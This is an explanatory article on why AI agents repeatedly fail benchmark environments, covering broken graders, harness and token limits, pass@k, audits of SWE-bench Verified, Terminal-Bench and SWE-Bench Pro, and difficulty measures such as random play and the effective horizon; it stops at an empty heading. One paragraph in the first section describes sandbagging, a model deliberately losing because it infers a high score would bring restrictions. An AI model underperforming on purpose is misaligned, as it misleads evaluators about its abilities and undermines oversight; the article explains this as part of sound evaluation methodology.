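# Why AI agents fail particular benchmark environments, and when repeated failure shows a limit of reasoning

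## What a persistent failure can mean

An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions as well as answer questions. It reads a description of its situation, picks an action (running a command, clicking a button, making a move in a game), sees the result and picks again, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that each end with an automatic check. The main result is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

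Benchmarks often include some tasks that an agent has never completed, however many times it tried. Some people take these failures as proof that language models can't plan, while others take them as proof that the test is flawed. Both problems occur, and the agent's percentage score doesn't distinguish between them.

### A warehouse and 64 failures

In an invented example, a robot must push six crates onto six marked squares in a warehouse. The floor is 12 squares by 12, with some inner walls, and the robot starts at the door. It pushes a crate by walking into it but can't pull one, so a crate that ends up in a corner can never be moved out. An agent attempts this puzzle 64 times and fails every time.

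An *environment* is a small world like this, with a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a rule that decides success. An agent benchmark is a set of environments. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an environment a "task", and many papers call it a "problem" or "test item".

The language model doesn't act on the warehouse directly. Software between the two turns the floor plan into text, adds instructions, converts the model's reply into a move, and controls how much of the earlier play stays in the model's input. It may also offer tools, such as a notepad or a way to run code. This software is the *harness*, and the model and harness together are the *agent*. Usage varies here too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the software around the model a "scaffold" and uses "harness" for the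 infrastructure that hosts the run and grades it.

The *grader* is the test or rule that marks the result as a success or a failure. In the warehouse, it is a short program that checks where the crates are when play stops. An *attempt* runs from the starting state until the agent succeeds, gives up or hits a limit. The limits make up the *budget*, which can be set in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), time, money, actions or number of attempts. For example, the warehouse agent might get 64 attempts, each with up to 400 moves and 200,000 tokens. If all 64 fail, its record is a *persistent failure*.

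### Hard for what?

Two attempts from the same starting state rarely go the same way, because a language model's output is normally partly random. Some variation remains even with the randomness setting at zero, for instance from the way a provider batches requests on its machines, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). An agent therefore has a *success probability*, the chance that one attempt succeeds.

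That chance can be very small without being zero. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, printed three programming problems for which a single answer from their model had a 0.9, a 0.17 and a 0.005 chance of passing the tests. Anyone who tried the last problem ten times would probably have written it off. For this reason evaluators also report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p is the success probability and the attempts are independent of one another, then

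pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent's chance of success on each attempt (p) is 0.005, its pass@64 is about 27%, so it would fail all 64 attempts nearly three times out of four. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may not be true. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shortage of memory can cause many attempts to fail at once, so all 64 failures may have a single cause.

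The value of p depends on the whole setup, not just the model or the puzzle. Suppose the harness shows only the squares next to the robot, and is then changed to show the full floor plan. p may rise from nearly zero to a half, even though the model and the positions of the crates are the same. A looser grader or a larger token limit can also raise p. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, counts the model, the harness, the interfaces for seeing and acting, the permissions and the budget as parts of what a score measures. The hosting company can matter too, because providers may serve the same model with a shorter context (the amount of text it can take in at once) or with its numbers stored at lower precision, and either can change how well it performs.

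Calling an environment hard is incomplete without saying which model it is hard for and what help that model had. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do needs a companion claim about *elicitation*, meaning the effort made to get the model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, tools, harness changes or further training. Without that, the paper argues, the claim only describes a testing configuration.

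### Six ways to fail 64 times

The simplest explanation for the 64 failures in the warehouse environment is that the environment is broken. One of the crates may start in a corner, where it can't be moved. Or the grader may require crate 1 on square 1 and crate 2 on square 2, while the instructions mention only "marked squares". In that case the agent could put every crate on a marked square in all 64 attempts and still be marked as failing each time. Anthropic writes in its guide that when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually faulty. That is a rule of thumb from one company's practice, and it should count for less when a benchmark's makers have already checked that each environment has a solution.

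The harness may be leaving out information the model needs. If it shows only the neighbouring squares and deletes old views to save space, then by move 50 the model has no record of where the first crate stood. Harnesses also break without anyone noticing, which *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) lists among the reasons why scores come out too low. For example, if the harness accepts "north" but silently ignores "North", a model that writes "North" will never move the robot away from the door, however sensible its plan is.

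The token cap on each attempt can also cause repeated failure. If the model reasons for about 1,000 tokens before every move and the shortest solution takes 230 moves, it will use up its 200,000 tokens at around move 200. Every attempt will then be graded a failure even though the robot was on course, and raising the 400-move limit would not help because the tokens run out first. Whether this makes the result misleading depends on what the benchmark is for, as Kirgis and colleagues note about token limits in general. A tight limit spoils a measurement of general ability, but the score is accurate if the benchmark is meant to measure this model with this harness and token budget. It is then an open question how far the score carries over to other settings.

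An agent can also fail 64 times because 64 attempts were too few. If it finds a good opening only once in 200 attempts on average, it can easily miss in all 64, even when nothing is wrong with the puzzle, the harness or the token limit. More attempts would eventually produce a success, even if each were no longer than before.

Most people take a persistent failure to mean that the model lacks a skill. In Sokoban, for example, a model might see the whole floor and have tokens to spare, yet in every attempt push a crate against an outer wall that has no target square along it. Crates can't be pulled, so that crate can no longer reach a target, but the model spends the rest of the attempt trying to get it back. More information, tokens or attempts would only lead to the same mistake.

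Finally, the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might infer from its instructions that a high score will lead to restrictions on it, and lose deliberately. Refusals also lower the score, but without any concealment. If the story says the crates are full of explosives, a model with safety training may decline to move them, and a simple grader will record a failure. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* offers a way to distinguish such cases from a missing skill. It proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", so a sandbagging model has the skill but isn't using it. This definition is hard to apply to language models because an attempt has to be recognisable by something other than its success.

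These causes can combine, which makes them harder to find. Suppose the warehouse harness has both the narrow view and the low token limit. Fixing either one alone still leaves 64 failures, because the model runs out of tokens even with a wider view and loses track of the crates even with a higher limit. An experimenter who changes one thing at a time would wrongly conclude that neither setting matters and that the model is at fault.

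People can also disagree about where the harness ends and the skill begins. Remembering where the crates are could be part of planning, or a separate demand that interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply an old distinction from cognitive science to this question. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Their example is a student who can't do a sum in their head but does it at once with pen and paper. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the habit of reading every failure on a test as a lack of the ability tested. A demand is auxiliary, in their sense, if it is conceptually independent of that ability and makes performance worse.

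That test works well for a harness that ignores capital letters. It works less well for memory in the warehouse environment, because remembering the warehouse floor is arguably part of planning. Someone has to specify beforehand what the environment is meant to measure, and reasonable people could disagree.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network may have learned a sound method for a problem while another process in the same network interferes with it. The warehouse model might handle dead ends well in general but use a memorised opening on this floor because it resembles a famous puzzle. By their definition, the model would still have the competence. Yet all 64 attempts would look just like those of a model that never understood corners, and a wider view or a longer attempt might not reveal the difference.

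### Four claims of rising strength

People who cite a persistent failure may be making any of four claims, and they often move from a weaker claim to a stronger one without new evidence.

1. *The agent failed these attempts.* This adds only that the log is accurate and that the grader returned "failure" each time.
2. *The agent fails at this budget.* This adds a forecast: further attempts with the same model, harness, grader and limits would fail too, or almost all of them would.
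3. *This model fails at any budget.* This adds that no increase in tokens, time, moves or attempts would bring success.
4. *No model of this kind could succeed.* This adds every other model of the same general design, including those that nobody has trained yet.

If a crate was stuck in a corner from the start, the puzzle was impossible. The record of 64 failures would still be accurate, and so would the forecast that the agent will keep failing at this budget, but the forecast would not be evidence about the agent's ability. Evaluators therefore have to check the environment before they draw conclusions about ability.

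It helps to say how low the chance of success must be before forecasting failure at a given budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning and reinforcement learning, divides tasks by a model's chance of solving them within a fixed computing budget. The bottom group contains tasks where the chance is practically zero, the top group contains tasks the model solves reliably, and the middle group contains tasks where the outcome is uncertain. The paper describes the bottom group as disconnected from anything the model can reach, but because the groups are defined for a fixed budget, a task's place in that group supports only a forecast of failure at that budget. If a warehouse agent always ran out of tokens at move 200, its task would fall in the bottom group, but a larger token allowance might move it out.

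Before saying that a model fails at any budget, someone has to rule out that the attempts were too short or too few, that the puzzle was broken, and that the model lost on purpose. The claim also has to specify whether the model is working unaided or with whatever tools help it, which "this model can't do it" leaves unclear. A model that can't solve the warehouse puzzle move by move might, if it can run code, write a search program that solves it in seconds. Finally, the claim has to exclude success by blind luck, because random moves would eventually solve almost any puzzle.

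Not everyone needs the stronger claims. A firm choosing warehouse software for next month only has to know whether the agent fails at a budget the firm can afford. Someone arguing that language models cannot plan has to show at least that they fail whatever the budget, and on a whole class of puzzles rather than one floor. A single success would be weaker evidence against that argument than it may seem, since a robot can stumble through one floor plan and get lost on the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that passing or failing one test does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

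A claim about every model with a given design has to be based on what a network with that design can and cannot compute. Running the warehouse agent 64,000 times would provide a lot of evidence about that agent, but very little about a model with the same design and different training.

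## Checking that the environment can be solved and is graded correctly

Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a zero score over many attempts usually points to a faulty task. The rule makes sense because agents solve more of the sound tasks as they improve, so tasks that can't be passed make up a growing share of those left unsolved.

### Why broken tasks collect among the unsolved

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 tasks, 50 (5%) are broken so that no attempt can pass. Current agents also fail to solve 95 (10%) of the other 950. Of the 145 unsolved tasks, 50 (about 34%) are therefore broken.

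A year later, better models leave only 2% of the sound tasks unsolved, or 19. Nobody has repaired the 50 broken ones, so they now make up 50 of the 69 unsolved tasks, about 72%. If b is the share of all tasks that are broken and u is the share of sound tasks that go unsolved, then

share of unsolved tasks that are broken = b / (b + (1 − b)u)

The share climbs towards 100% as u falls towards zero. The benchmark's unsolved tasks have become much weaker evidence of what models can't do, even though the benchmark itself hasn't got any worse in that year.

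The formula assumes that agents never pass broken tasks, which is slightly too strict. If a test requires a function name that the instructions never mention, an agent will occasionally guess it. Broken tasks should therefore also appear among those an agent sometimes solves, but less often than among those it never solves. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both groups by giving a small model eight attempts at each of 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. A test rejected correct solutions in 74% of the tasks the model never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

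The team counted a task as flawed only if its tests rejected an actual alternative solution that followed the task description. AI models wrote these solutions and judged whether they were reasonable, without knowing how often the small model had solved each task, so they couldn't infer a flaw from its failures. Human labels from a separate project show a similar split, 61% against 21%. The 74% is so high partly because b is large in SWE-Gym, where more than half of the 2,001 tasks whose tests the team judged had a flaw of this kind.

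### Audits of well-known benchmarks

Benchmarks that people have screened have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, each made from a bug report in an open-source Python project. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests grade its change. OpenAI put the set together in 2024 and had three engineers review each candidate task to remove unfair tests.

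In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was tests that accept only one particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functions that the description didn't specify.

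One of the flawed problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reported that the tool's diagrams leave out type information and gave an example of the output they wanted. The hidden tests start by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the bug report. If an agent gives its function a different name, or fixes the bug without a new function, the tests crash on the import line before checking any diagrams.

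OpenAI doesn't report a matching review of the problems o3 solved, so we can't conclude from the 59.4% alone that the flaws caused the failures. The comparison in SWE-Gym makes it likely that they did, though SWE-Gym is a different and less carefully screened collection.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI, had put the benchmark's error rate at only 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. Like OpenAI, they checked problems that models had failed rather than a random sample of all 500. They found 85 problems that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. They reached 10% by also applying that rate to problems that only one or two entries had solved.

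Most of the gap comes from the percentages having different denominators. OpenAI's 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems it audited, which comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true figure could be higher, since the audit left out the other 362. Some disagreement remains, because 35% and 59% are both rates among failed problems. The two groups reviewed different subsets, and six engineers may notice things that two researchers miss. Leniency is a less likely explanation, since Brand and Denain say they deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid. A random sample of the 500 would give an estimate of the overall error rate, but neither group drew one.

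OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. In one task, the instructions show lines of text that begin with a single space, but the hidden tests require two.

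In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for hard tasks among 6,627 from 54 benchmarks. They kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most six of 18 attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307, human reviewers chose 100, and further rounds of repair left 82. The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The share of broken tasks was probably higher before any screening, because the AI auditor had already removed three quarters of the hard tasks, many of them for the same kinds of fault. In four tasks from a benchmark called GAIA2, the simulation never triggered the events that the grader required, so every attempt ran out of time whatever the agent did. The fault was in the software that converted GAIA2 to the project's format, which shows that conversion can break a sound task.

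### What happens after repair

If repairing a task turns failures into successes, that is better evidence of a flaw than a reviewer's opinion. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. They found defects in 28 tasks, even though the benchmark had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. In 16 of these tasks the instructions did not match the tests, in 12 something outside the task, such as a software package or website, had changed since release, and in 8 the time, memory or other settings were inadequate. Some tasks had more than one defect.

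They then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. The table gives pass rates across agents for five of the repaired tasks.

| Task | Part repaired | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| sam-cell-seg | instructions, tests | 0% | 53.3% |
| install-windows-3.11 | instructions, tests | 0% | 23.3% |
| filter-js-from-html | instructions, time, memory | 0% | 6.7% |
| polyglot-c-py | tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
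| overfull-hbox | reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Every agent had failed the first three tasks. According to the release note from Terminal-Bench (2026), the repaired version has no task that every agent fails, which suggests that the tasks nobody could solve on this benchmark were all defective. The third task shows that a broken task can also be hard. Agents have solved it since the repair, but they still fail it more than nine times in ten.

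Overall scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them passable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. So a benchmark can rank agents quite well and still be misleading about what they can't do.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) in SWE-Bench Pro. That share is more than double OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the 480 tasks, they changed only the grading files, for instance to stop the grader from running a project's entire test suite. The 480 also include tasks that were too easy to pass.

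One repair concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it must use the folder name instead, so agents sensibly reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepted only "Sample". Once the team added to the instructions that ".app" should be removed, all five systems it tried solved the task. Of the 27 repaired instructions, 18 were for tasks that every earlier agent setup had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

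Adding to the instructions can also make a task easier than its author intended, and the two teams disagree about how to repair a task whose instructions and tests conflict. Dan and colleagues never loosen a test to fit the instructions, because that would change what the benchmark measures. They correct the instructions, or drop the task if the test is at fault. Buchanan and colleagues more often change the test so that it accepts any correct solution, because they think spelling out what the grader wants gives away part of the answer. Changing the test makes a persistent failure easier to interpret. If the agent now passes with the same instructions, the old test was at fault.

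### Ways to check a task

The easiest check is to run a solution known to be correct and see whether the grader accepts it. This catches missing software, impossible time limits and puzzles that are unsolvable because a crate starts in a corner. It also tests the evaluator's setup. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) replaced the official SWE-bench grading software with its own, and known-correct solutions then failed on 23 of 50 tasks. Without this check, the study would have attributed all 23 failures to the models.

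Checking tasks once at release isn't enough, because those that depend on the outside world can stop working later. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks they examined in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. The broken tasks lowered one agent's measured success rate on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

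A reference solution shows only that one solution passes. If the warehouse grader requires crate 1 to be on square 1, and the designer's solution happens to put it there, the check succeeds without revealing the flaw. The pylint task has this problem, since the original fix uses the function name its programmer chose.

Having someone solve the task without seeing the reference is a better test of the instructions. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), two people independently complete every task from start to finish before release. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer write a solution from each repaired instruction, without access to the original task or the reference, and kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Human solves can also be used to measure difficulty, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3. But they are expensive, and may not be available for tasks that few people can do.

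It also helps to read what the agents submitted. Dan and colleagues had an AI model review the failed attempts of four agent setups and decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which had been missed by an earlier audit that compared only the instructions, tests and reference solutions. Some flaws are hard to see until a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Zhang and colleagues looked for such flaws without waiting for an agent to fail. For each suspicious test, they had a model write a solution that followed the description but differed from the reference on the suspicious point, and then ran the test on it.

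### Automated auditors compared with people

AI models now do much of this checking. An automated auditor is an agent that receives a task's instructions, files and tests, sometimes with records of past attempts, and reports flaws according to a fixed list of criteria. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran one on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major issue, defined as one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks.

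That figure probably overstates how many tasks are unsolvable. When human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The auditor also missed 7 of the 21 issues it was tested on, which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench had fixed independently.

Neither people nor AI reviewers consistently find more flaws. OpenAI's engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while its agents marked 200. The engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro V2, however, rejected the AI auditors' complaints about 45 of 200 flagged tasks, most often complaints that the instructions gave away the solution. OpenAI's engineers and agents reviewed only the 286 tasks that the first filter had picked out, so neither could find flaws that the filter had missed.

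Two auditors can also agree and both be wrong. For Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, two AI models judged the same 74 tasks and reached the same decision on 89% of them, but this measures consistency more than accuracy. When Buchanan and colleagues tried their own auditor on 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, people confirmed flaws in 12 of the 14 tasks it flagged. They also found flaws it had missed. One was a wrong reference answer, which takes knowledge of the subject to notice. Another was a grader that gave different results between runs, which takes repeated runs to detect.

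An audit reduces the share of broken tasks among the unsolved ones, but not to zero. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same auditor flagged 71% of the tasks that eventually needed repair. This figure is generous because the auditor's findings helped decide which tasks to repair. If an audit removed 71% of the 50 broken tasks in the invented benchmark, about 14 would remain. The better models also can't solve 19 sound tasks, so broken tasks would still make up about 43% of the unsolved ones. Some statistical models of benchmark results account for broken tasks with a parameter for whether a task is feasible.

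### Graders that pass bad work

A grader can also pass an agent that has not done the task. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests, some airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the booking database unchanged. Because the grader counts an unchanged database as success on these tasks, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o that attempted the tasks had scored 35%.

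Running an agent that does nothing takes little effort and immediately exposes a grader that gives credit for no work. Finding subtler faults requires attempts that are almost right. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) test graders on reference solutions with a step cut short or one output file corrupted. They also delete individual checks from a grader to see whether the verdict on any prepared attempt changes. If none does, either the check does nothing or the attempts are too crude to test it.

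Such faults are common. In the SWE-Gym audit, a test script showed that at least 26% of the distinct solutions that passed had broken something that worked before. One Terminal-Bench task in the table above, overfull-hbox, became harder after repair for a similar reason. A faulty build had left its grader with nothing to compare answers against, so the grader had been accepting answers that the repaired one rejects.

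False passes can hide persistent failures, because an environment that no agent has really solved may still show a respectable pass rate. They also weaken the most convenient evidence that a task is solvable, which is that some agent has solved it. Dan and colleagues rely partly on this evidence, noting that at least one frontier system solves each of their 642 remaining tasks, but they also ran the reference solutions and had engineers test the repaired instructions.

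Even a correct solution can be misleading if the model remembers it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, apparently from release notes in its training data. Because the benchmark counts that problem as solved, an audit of unsolved problems would miss it.

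## Measuring difficulty from the environment itself

An audit can show that an environment is solvable, but not how hard it is. Calling it hard because a model keeps failing is circular if the aim is to explain those failures. Researchers have therefore developed measures that don't depend on the model's results. Most use a simpler or better understood solver instead, such as a player who presses buttons at random, a member of the public or a textbook learning algorithm. The difficulty rating therefore depends on the choice of solver.

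### Random play

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game is one environment with at least six levels, the first of which is a tutorial. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the benchmark, wanted to be sure nobody could win by luck, and it describes its checks in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

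Their software first turns a level into a graph. It starts from the opening position, tries each valid action and records the resulting position. Each distinct position becomes a point, and each action becomes an arrow from one point to another. When two routes lead to the same position, the software merges them, which keeps the graph much smaller than a list of every sequence of moves. It stops when it has found all the reachable positions or hits a limit on time or size.

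The graph gives the chance that a random player wins. A winning position has a chance of 1 and a lost position has a chance of 0. Any other position s has the average chance of the positions that its A actions lead to:

w(s) = (w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(s_A)) / A

Solving these equations together gives the chance of winning from the opening position. For the first level of the game ls20, it is exactly 1 in 355. An incomplete graph can still give bounds on this chance. For example, counting every unexplored position as a loss gives the lowest possible value, and counting them all as wins gives the highest.

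The foundation allows random play to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, except on tutorial levels such as the one in ls20. A level that offers four moves at each step and allows no mistakes must require at least seven correct moves in a row to meet this limit, because six moves give only 4,096 possible sequences (4⁶), while seven give 16,384 (4⁷). If the player must click exact grid cells, two correct clicks are enough.

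The foundation also runs a random player for a million steps and requires that it beat no level after the tutorial. If each try takes 100 steps, the player gets 10,000 tries and has about a 63% chance of beating a level right at the limit at least once. This check is less exact than the graph, but it also works on levels with too many positions to list.

These checks make successes easier to trust. At a level right at the limit, 64 random attempts have only a 0.6% chance of including a win, so an agent that wins there probably isn't lucky. The checks are less informative about failures, except where random play does well. On the first level of ls20, a random player has a 94% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 tries. If a model failed all 1,000, something would be keeping it from winning, perhaps a mistaken idea of the goal or a harness that drops some of its moves.

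In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) compared several players on six preview games that the foundation released before the full benchmark. With 4,000 actions per game, a random player solved six levels of the three private games. An agent built on GPT-4.1, an older model, solved five. The agent had only one run, so the one-level gap doesn't show that it was worse than random, but an agent that understood the games should have solved far more levels.

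Rudakov and colleagues also wrote a search program that learns nothing. It keeps a graph of the positions it has seen and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. In eight-hour runs it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, and it got stuck on levels with too many positions to search.

The number of available actions was a poor guide to where the program would succeed. The game ls20 has four actions, while vc33 has 4,096, one for each cell the player can click. When allowed to take 4,000 actions per game, the program solved two levels of ls20 and five of vc33. It had first grouped neighbouring cells of the same colour into objects, and in vc33 the objects that mattered were easy to see. With the same grouping, the random player solved five levels in vc33 alone, up from three across all the public games. A difficulty rating based on random play therefore depends on what counts as an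 action, which a harness can change.

### Testing people

The foundation also tested each game on ten members of the public. A game qualified only if at least two of them independently completed every level the first time they saw it. Players had no instructions and one attempt, although they could restart a level. Staff asked them to finish up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. When too few people finished a game, the developers looked for the level where players dropped out and watched recordings to see what had confused them.

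The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two people have solved each one. But the results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to only 145 full solves in 342 attempts (42%), and the foundation made the public games easier than the private ones. The two-solve rule is also lenient, since a game that only one person in ten can solve would still pass about 26% of the time if ten people tried it.

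The results by level are more useful than the solve rate. The table shows four of the public games.

| Game | Levels | Attempts | Full solves | Levels completed by the best ten players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 2, 2 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

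Only two people finished bp35 and two finished sp80, but the games get hard at different points. In bp35, ten players got through at least six of the nine levels, so the main obstacle comes late. In sp80, most players were stuck by the third level. An agent that fails at the level where people also drop out may be facing the same obstacle, while one that fails at a level nearly everyone passes probably has a problem that people don't.

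People also fail for lack of time or patience. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, well short of the 20-minute mark. Participants had 90 minutes for a series of games and earned $5 for each one they solved, which gave them a reason to abandon a difficult game and try the next. The foundation excluded people who rushed through with little effort, but many of the remaining failures probably happened because someone gave up rather than because they were unable to solve the game.

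A person completing a game shows that the game has a solution, that the grader accepts that solution and that finding it takes no specialist knowledge, but not how hard the game is for a machine. Eight of 11 people finished cd82, yet no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels in a harness that kept its earlier reasoning, although the game and its human solve rate hadn't changed.

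### How simple a good strategy can be

A random player has no strategy, so its results don't show whether a simple strategy would work. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposed grading an environment as easy if many simple policies do well in it, and hard if only complicated ones do. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action from what the agent has seen so far, and its complexity is the length of the shortest program that carries it out (its Kolmogorov complexity).

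The complexity of the environment itself would be a bad substitute. An environment might show a patternless stream of 0s and 1s and reward the agent for repeating each one. Describing the stream or listing the correct actions takes a lot of information, but the policy is just "copy what you see".

An obvious way to score difficulty is to find the simplest policy that earns the highest reward. That score is fragile, because a much simpler policy may earn almost as much. Hernández-Orallo instead imagines a solver that draws policies at random and favours short ones, so that each extra bit of length halves a policy's chance of selection. If N is the number of policies it must draw to have an even chance of finding one that is good enough, the difficulty is

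D = log₂ N

Each extra point of difficulty doubles the number of policies to try. The evaluator decides how close to the best reward is good enough. Repeating the calculation for every such threshold gives the *environment response curve*, which shows the reward a solver can expect at each level of ability θ, where a solver of ability θ can try about 2^θ policies.

Hernández-Orallo tried this on a ring of 21 cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and change at every step by a fixed rule. The agent sits on a cell, can move or change the cell's value, and earns more when there are more 1s nearby. He generated 1,900 short programs as policies and ran them under four different rules. To match the best of them, the solver needed about 30 draws under rule 184 and 480 under rule 110. When it only had to get three quarters of the way from the average reward to the best, rule 110 was easier, needing about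 9 draws compared with 12 for rule 184.

That switch disappeared in a larger sample of 9,500 policies, where the number of draws for rule 110 rose from 9 to about 470. The best policy in the larger sample had a reward of 0.81, up from 0.74, which raised the threshold for "good enough" to about 0.75. No policy in the smaller sample had reached that level. The measure therefore works only if someone has already found a policy close to the best, which may not be the case for an environment that nobody has solved.

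The experiment also shows that random play can miss simple policies that do extremely well. Under rule 184, the policies' scores ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, while 100 players that moved at random all scored close to the middle.

### The effective horizon

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. If it has A actions at each of T steps, there are A^T possible sequences, and in the worst case it has to try nearly all of them. Standard algorithms often learn much faster, but sometimes they fail completely. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property of environments that would predict whether an algorithm learns quickly or fails.

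Their measure comes from a simple way of choosing actions. From the current position, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays on at random until the end, and it does this m times. It then averages the rewards, takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next position. This takes T²Aᵏm steps in total, which they rewrite as T²A^H, where

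H = k + log_A m

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Roughly, it is how many steps ahead the algorithm has to plan thoroughly if it leaves the rest to random play.

Suppose a puzzle has four actions at each of ten steps and gives a reward only for completing the one correct sequence out of 4¹⁰ (about a million). After a correct first action, random play succeeds once in 4⁹ = 262,144 tries, so the algorithm needs roughly that many tries to notice that the first action was right. With k = 1, H is about 1 + 9 = 10, the full length of the puzzle.

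Now suppose the player earns a point for each correct action until its first mistake. A correct first action always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns nothing, so the algorithm has to try each action only once. With k = 1 and m = 1, H is 1, and the number of steps falls from about 100 million to 400. H stays at 1 even if the player receives all its points at the end, because the algorithm still sees the total score after each try. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the first version, since the player gets feedback only when it completes a level.

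To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 environments, including shortened Atari games and small grid puzzles, and trained two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, on each one for five million steps. Where training succeeded, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual amount of training was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. For a formula based on the number of states, the correlations were only 0.26 and 0.31. The effective horizon also predicted whether training would succeed. When training succeeded in one environment and failed in another, the measure rated the first as easier 92% of the time.

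Calculating H exactly requires a complete list of states, which can't be obtained for most agent benchmarks. The theory covers only environments without chance events. It also leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one situation what worked in a similar one, which is a serious gap for language models because they bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new task. The definition does allow another policy to replace random play. In principle that policy could be a language model, but H would then describe the model and the environment together.

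### Features of software tasks

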